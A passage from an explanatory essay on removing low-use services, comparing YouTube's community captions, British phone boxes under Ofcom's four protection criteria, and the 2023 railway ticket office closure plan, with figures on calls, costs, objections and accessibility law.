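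This case meets two of the three tests for a harmful removal fairly well. Low use was one of the main reasons given, and in 2020 the substitutes were poor for many of the people affected. It is unknown whether the captions were worth more than the cost of policing them. YouTube published no estimate of that cost, and the approval rule had already shifted most of the policing to creators.

### Calls from British phone boxes

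The number of British phone boxes fell from about 92,000 in 1992 to about 40,000 in 2017, and BT, which runs nearly all of them, removed almost 20,000 more by 2020, according to *Historical data on numbers of telephone boxes and calls* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. People spent about 800 million minutes on calls from phone boxes in 2002, 7 million in 2020 and 4 million in 2021/22.

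A few of the remaining calls were potentially very important. Ofcom's *Calling all payphone users* (2021) reports about 5 million calls in the year to May 2020. Almost 150,000 went to the emergency services, 25,000 to Childline, a helpline for children, and 20,000 to Samaritans, a helpline for people in distress, which together was about 4% of all calls.

The destination of a call gives a rough indication of its value, which a count of clicks or page views doesn't. BT's *Review of the telephony universal service obligation* (2022), a response to Ofcom's proposals, reported that operators identified about a third of emergency calls from phone boxes as hoaxes, and said that the true share was higher. Almost 7,000 calls to the NHS's medical advice line came from one box in six months, while the average for the others was four, so a usage count would have made that box look like the most valuable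 in the country.

BT spent just over £9 million a year on phone boxes. If 100,000 emergency calls were genuine, each cost about £90, assuming all other calls were worth nothing. Many of the callers could have borrowed a mobile or knocked on a door, and if nine in ten had another phone within reach, the cost rises to about £900 for each caller who didn't. That is still cheap if many of those calls were about heart attacks or fires, but expensive if most were about minor matters that could wait.

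BT also cited a 2020 survey in which only 8% of people said they had used a payphone in the past year. That share of British adults is more than four million people. Payphones carried 5 million calls a year, so these users would have made little more than one call each. Either the survey overstated use or many people needed a phone box about once a year, much as most film renters occasionally want an obscure title.

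### Ofcom's four criteria

Since June 2022, Ofcom's rules have protected some phone boxes regardless of call volume. The rules apply to the last box at a site, meaning one more than 400 metres' walk from the next. BT can remove other boxes without consulting anyone, and the rules don't cover private land such as stations and airports (Ofcom, *Protecting essential phone boxes*, 2023). BT can't remove a last box that meets any of four criteria (Ofcom, *Stronger protections for thousands of essential phone boxes*, 2022).

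Under Ofcom's *Guidance on public call boxes*, a box stays if at least one of the four national mobile networks doesn't cover its site, however few calls people make from it. If Ofcom's coverage map doesn't show a good indoor signal on every network, an engineer makes at least five one-minute calls on each network from points within 50 metres of the box. At least 90% must succeed for the site to count as covered, so with only five calls, a single failure is enough to keep the box.

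BT objected that a phone box nobody had ever used to make a call would be protected from removal if only three mobile networks covered the area. It argued that residents can choose a network that works where they live, and that any mobile can make an emergency call over whichever network is available. This objection is strong for emergencies but weaker for a visitor who needs to reach a relative, and it doesn't apply to people without a working mobile. About 4% of British adults didn't own a mobile.

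A phone box is also protected from removal if it is in a place where accidents or suicides are frequent. BT supported protecting boxes where suicides are frequent but not those at accident sites, because people had made only five calls in a year from all its boxes to the two main breakdown services. However, someone who has been in a serious crash is more likely to call an ambulance than a breakdown service.

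The third criterion is that the phone box was used for at least 52 calls in the past twelve months, or one a week. Ofcom corrects this count in ways that few software companies do. BT can leave out hoax calls. It must add the calls that people would probably have made while the box was broken, so 30 calls from a box that worked for only half the year count as about 60. It must also add the calls from any neighbouring box that it removed in the past year.

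BT wanted a minimum of 120 calls. It estimated that a box needs 494 calls a year to cover its costs, and warned that one determined resident could reach 52 with a few short calls. The threshold makes little difference to what BT loses on each box. If the £9 million is spread over about 21,000 boxes, each box costs roughly £430 a year and each call brings in about 87 pence. A box with 52 calls then loses about £385, and one with 120 calls loses about £325. A lower threshold mainly protects more boxes, which mattered a great deal because usage had fallen so far. In 2022, Ofcom gave figures of 2.3 million calls from about 20,000 boxes, an average of only 115 per box.

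The last criterion covers any evidence of need that the others miss, such as genuine calls to helplines or a village's reliance on its phone box during a flood. BT called this criterion a way for councils to keep their old veto. It reported that phone boxes accounted for only 389 calls to the National Domestic Abuse Helpline in a year, about 0.4% of all contacts. But BT also accepted that even a small number of such calls can have great social value, partly because a phone box is anonymous. For someone whose partner checks their mobile, a phone box may be much safer than calling from the mobile.

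The criteria protect any phone box whose usage is above a threshold. BT can remove a box below the threshold only if it finds no other reason to keep it.

### How many boxes remain

Ofcom estimated in 2021 that the criteria would protect about 5,000 boxes. By June 2022 it expected fewer, because mobile coverage had improved and people were making fewer calls, but it counted at least 1,400 boxes in areas without good coverage. It was unclear how many others would qualify, according to the BBC's *At least 1,400 rural phone boxes protected from closing*. If protecting a box costs £430 a year, protecting 5,000 costs about £2 million a year. If a saved life is valued at £2 million, the boxes would together have to save about one life a year to justify that cost.

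BT's *Public payphones service levels and closures* gives figures for the year to March 2026, which can be compared with those BT published two years earlier:

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes at the end of the year | 15,680 | 10,338 |
| Boxes not in full working order | 3,280 | 1,921 |
| Removal proposals | 903 | 1,099 |
| Last boxes at a site removed | 312 | 0 |
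| Last boxes kept after local objections | 13 | 156 |
| Last boxes kept after a review | 0 | 22 |

BT lost a third of its phone boxes in two years, but in the second year covered here it removed none that were the last at their site. Most of the lost boxes probably had another nearby. BT may yet remove some last boxes, since it may still be deciding on some of its 1,099 proposals. Objections succeeded much more often than before, which suggests that councils had learned to use the rules or that BT was now proposing to remove boxes people cared about more.

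Nearly one in five protected boxes didn't fully work in March 2026. The rules were still in force that April, according to Ofcom's *Public phone boxes* (2023), but boxes also need new equipment because the old telephone network is closing. The switch to the new network is due to finish by January 2027, according to *Ofcom growth goals 2026 to 2027*. Unlike the old network, the new one doesn't power the phones, so BT must fit batteries that last at least three hours in the boxes people are likely to need during a power cut.

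### The plan to close railway ticket offices

On 5 July 2023, thirteen train companies announced plans to close ticket offices. Eslamdoust (2025), who leads a rail union, puts the number at nearly 1,000 across England in *Saving ScotRail*. By then, stations accounted for only about 12% of ticket sales on average. The companies argued that staff would be more useful on the concourse than behind a window. According to a UK Parliament transcript, David Horne, a train company executive who had started his career in a ticket office, told MPs that thirty years earlier everybody had bought tickets at ticket offices because the internet didn't exist.

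A ticket office's share of sales measures only one of the things it does. A blind passenger who asks a clerk for help reaching the platform may buy nothing. The Department for Transport's *Secretary of State for Transport's Ticketing and Settlement Agreement ticket office guidance* (2023) asks companies to describe the other services that an office provides, such as access to lifts and accessible toilets, a known place to get help, and the reassurance of having staff around.

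Under the same guidance, a company can normally cut an office's opening hours as a "minor change", without consulting the public, if the office sells an average of no more than seven tickets an hour during the hours the company wants to drop. It can cut as much as seven hours from a 14-hour day. At seven tickets an hour, those seven hours would account for 49 tickets a day, or about 15,000 a year if the office opens six days a week. A company has to consult the public to close an office completely.

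The consultation was due to last only 21 days, but the rail companies extended the deadline to 1 September. Evidence to the UK Parliament listed seven rail brands that never provided their proposals in Braille and two that didn't publish them in British Sign Language. A coalition of disability organisations opposed the closures "in the strongest possible terms" in VODG's *Objection to ticket office closure proposals*.

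Two passenger watchdogs, Transport Focus and London TravelWatch, received 750,000 responses between them. *Ticket office consultation* (2023) reports that of the 585,178 responses Transport Focus received, 583,166 were objections, 721 were supportive and 1,291 were neither. The main concerns were buying tickets, getting information and getting help with a journey.

These numbers show strong opposition, but they don't measure how many passengers needed a ticket office. Many of the responses followed templates from a rail union and a workers' rights network, and one person could object separately to every company. Transport Focus surveyed 4,156 of the respondents and found that nearly half were over 65 and 20% had a long-term condition that limited what they could do. Almost seven in ten took a train at least a few times a month, so the survey provides little information about people who had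 already stopped travelling because it was too hard.

Transport Focus considered more than the number of objections. Under an agreement between the train companies, closing a ticket office must improve service or save money, and passengers must still have widespread and easy access to tickets. The watchdog accepted that habits had changed and supported moving staff out of some ticket offices in principle. After talks, most companies restored the staffing hours they had planned to cut, and a few revised plans met most of its criteria.

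Transport Focus still objected to every ticket office plan on 31 October 2023, mainly because the substitutes weren't ready. At some stations, passengers might have been unable to pay in cash or buy a railcard, or might have faced long queues at the machines. The companies had also proposed "Welcome Points", where passengers could go for help, but only after the consultation had started and without testing them. Transport Focus' *Train station ticket office consultation* (2023) reported that the government then asked the companies to withdraw their plans.

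### Changes since 2023

The companies have since tested the substitute, called Welcome Points, at 37 stations. In October 2026 the Rail Delivery Group, which represents the companies, began installing them around the network. It had designed them with help from disability organisations. One user said they had allowed her to travel by train for the first time in fifteen years, according to Good News For The UK's *New 'Welcome Points' rolled out at railway stations to improve passenger accessibility* (2026). Her experience can't show how well they work for others, but it suggests that ticket offices weren't meeting everyone's needs either. If Welcome Points work well, the case for closing some offices will be stronger than it was in 2023.

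The rules have changed little. Transport Focus still applies the same two conditions to major changes (Transport Focus, 2026). In *Great British Railways*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, junior transport minister Keir Mather said the duty to consult would continue as the train companies moved into public ownership (Mather, 2026). But in another answer that month, he said the government was considering whether the agreement containing this duty should change to suit Great British Railways, the new public body that will run the railways.

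In Wales, low use has recently been a reason to add a service. The public operator is spending £1 million on help points at 48 locations, where passengers can speak to someone for travel advice. It is concentrating on stations with no staff or few trains, according to Jones (2026), in *Dozens of Welsh railway stations to get new passenger Help Points*. The average cost is about £21,000 per location, much less than employing someone to serve a few passengers a day.

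### Duties to serve few people

A universal service obligation is a legal duty to offer a basic service to everyone at an affordable price, even where too few people use it to cover its cost. BT has one for telephones, which includes providing enough phone boxes to meet the public's reasonable needs. The phone boxes cost BT £9 million a year, or about 32 pence for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households. Many people might pay that much for the option of using a phone box in an emergency, but this average doesn't justify any particular box. BT has to cover the cost itself, while some other countries have a public or industry fund.

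Disability law protects a group of people rather than a particular service. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires companies to make reasonable adjustments so that disabled people can use their services. A train company may therefore close a ticket office if disabled passengers can get equivalent help another way. Canada's law requires companies such as YouTube to publish accessibility plans and take feedback, which is a much weaker protection for any one feature. British Deaf News wrote that American disability law did not cover YouTube, though US courts have disagreed about how far that law applies to websites.

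The European Accessibility Act, which has applied in the European Union since June 2025, sets accessibility requirements for products and services such as online shops, banking, e-books and ticket machines. A company can claim an exemption if meeting a requirement would be a disproportionate burden, but it has to compare its costs with the estimated benefit to disabled people, taking into account how much and how often people use the product or service. Low usage can therefore support an exemption but isn't enough on its own. Very small companies that provide services are exempt.

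The main objection to such duties is that they preserve things nobody needs. BT gave a good example from the old phone box rules, which let a council veto the removal of the last box in an area. Some councils kept unused boxes for reasons unrelated to telephones, or for no stated reason, while others agreed to lose theirs, so a box's survival could depend more on the council than on need. BT also pointed out that ten European countries, including France, Sweden and Denmark, had abolished the duty to provide phone boxes, and that another ten had chosen not to impose it on any company. This shows that many governments thought phone boxes were no longer necessary, but BT gave no evidence of what happened to people who had relied on them.

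Ofcom's criteria partly address this objection because a box can lose its protection. Once all four networks reach a village, its box needs another reason to stay protected. Attachment to the red kiosk doesn't count, but a local body can buy the kiosk for £1 and put something else in it. More than 6,000 kiosks now have other uses, such as housing a defibrillator or a small library. *Old technologies in a modern communications landscape*, a study of Ofcom's consultation, concluded that phone boxes are economically inefficient but socially valuable.

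Duties can also make companies reluctant to offer new services. BT's modern street hubs provide free calls and Wi-Fi, and BT asked Ofcom not to apply the phone box rules to them because it wanted to be free to change or remove the hubs. If every experiment became a permanent obligation, companies would have good reason to try fewer services for small groups.

### What decided the outcomes

The size of the protest doesn't explain why the three services fared differently.

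| Service | Evidence of low use | Who outside the company could block a removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's community captions | Under 0.001% of channels in a month | Nobody | Ended in 2020 |
| Phone boxes | Call minutes down 99.5% in twenty years | Ofcom, through its rules | Last boxes stay if they meet a criterion |
| Ticket offices | About 12% of sales | Passenger watchdogs, then the government | Plan withdrawn in 2023 |

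YouTube's critics collected over 470,000 signatures, and Transport Focus received about 585,000 responses. Neither figure measures how many people needed the service. YouTube could ignore the petition, but the train companies had to satisfy a watchdog that could demand evidence about substitutes.

After the watchdogs objected, the companies could still have asked the transport secretary to decide, and the secretary could have approved the closures. The government instead asked the companies to withdraw the plans, so political pressure probably mattered as well. Ticket offices also handled 12% of sales, so many voters used them. The same procedure might not have saved a service for a rarer need, with 0.1% of sales.

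The phone boxes are better evidence that rules can protect a rare need, because some remain in service with hardly any calls. The rules also include more useful criteria than how much people use a service: whether there is a substitute, how serious the need is, and whether the usage count is fair. YouTube's announcement listed substitutes, but the company published no evidence that they worked for the people losing the feature.

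### Losses that nobody protested against

These cases are well known because people fought over them. Rikki Poynter already had an audience, rail unions had jobs to defend, and the red phone box is a national symbol. Services whose users have no organisation to represent them can disappear without press coverage, even when people need them.

Cases like these can make removing services for low use look more harmful than it usually is. BT took out nearly 20,000 phone boxes in about three years, and there is no published record of harm from most of these removals. In the review that produced the four criteria, Ofcom also proposed to end the duty to provide fax services and to let phone boxes stop offering calls to international and premium-rate numbers, which made up about 1% of calls. BT agreed to both. Most people had cheaper ways to send a document or ring abroad, and neither change is likely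 to appear in a list of lost services.

Protests can also miss people who are badly affected. Someone who reads Braille couldn't easily object to a plan that wasn't available in Braille. A child who rings Childline from a phone box so that nobody at home finds out is unlikely to write to the council about keeping the box. Call records can reveal the child's need without the child coming forward, so before BT removes the last box at a site, it must tell the council how many calls went to emergency services and helplines.
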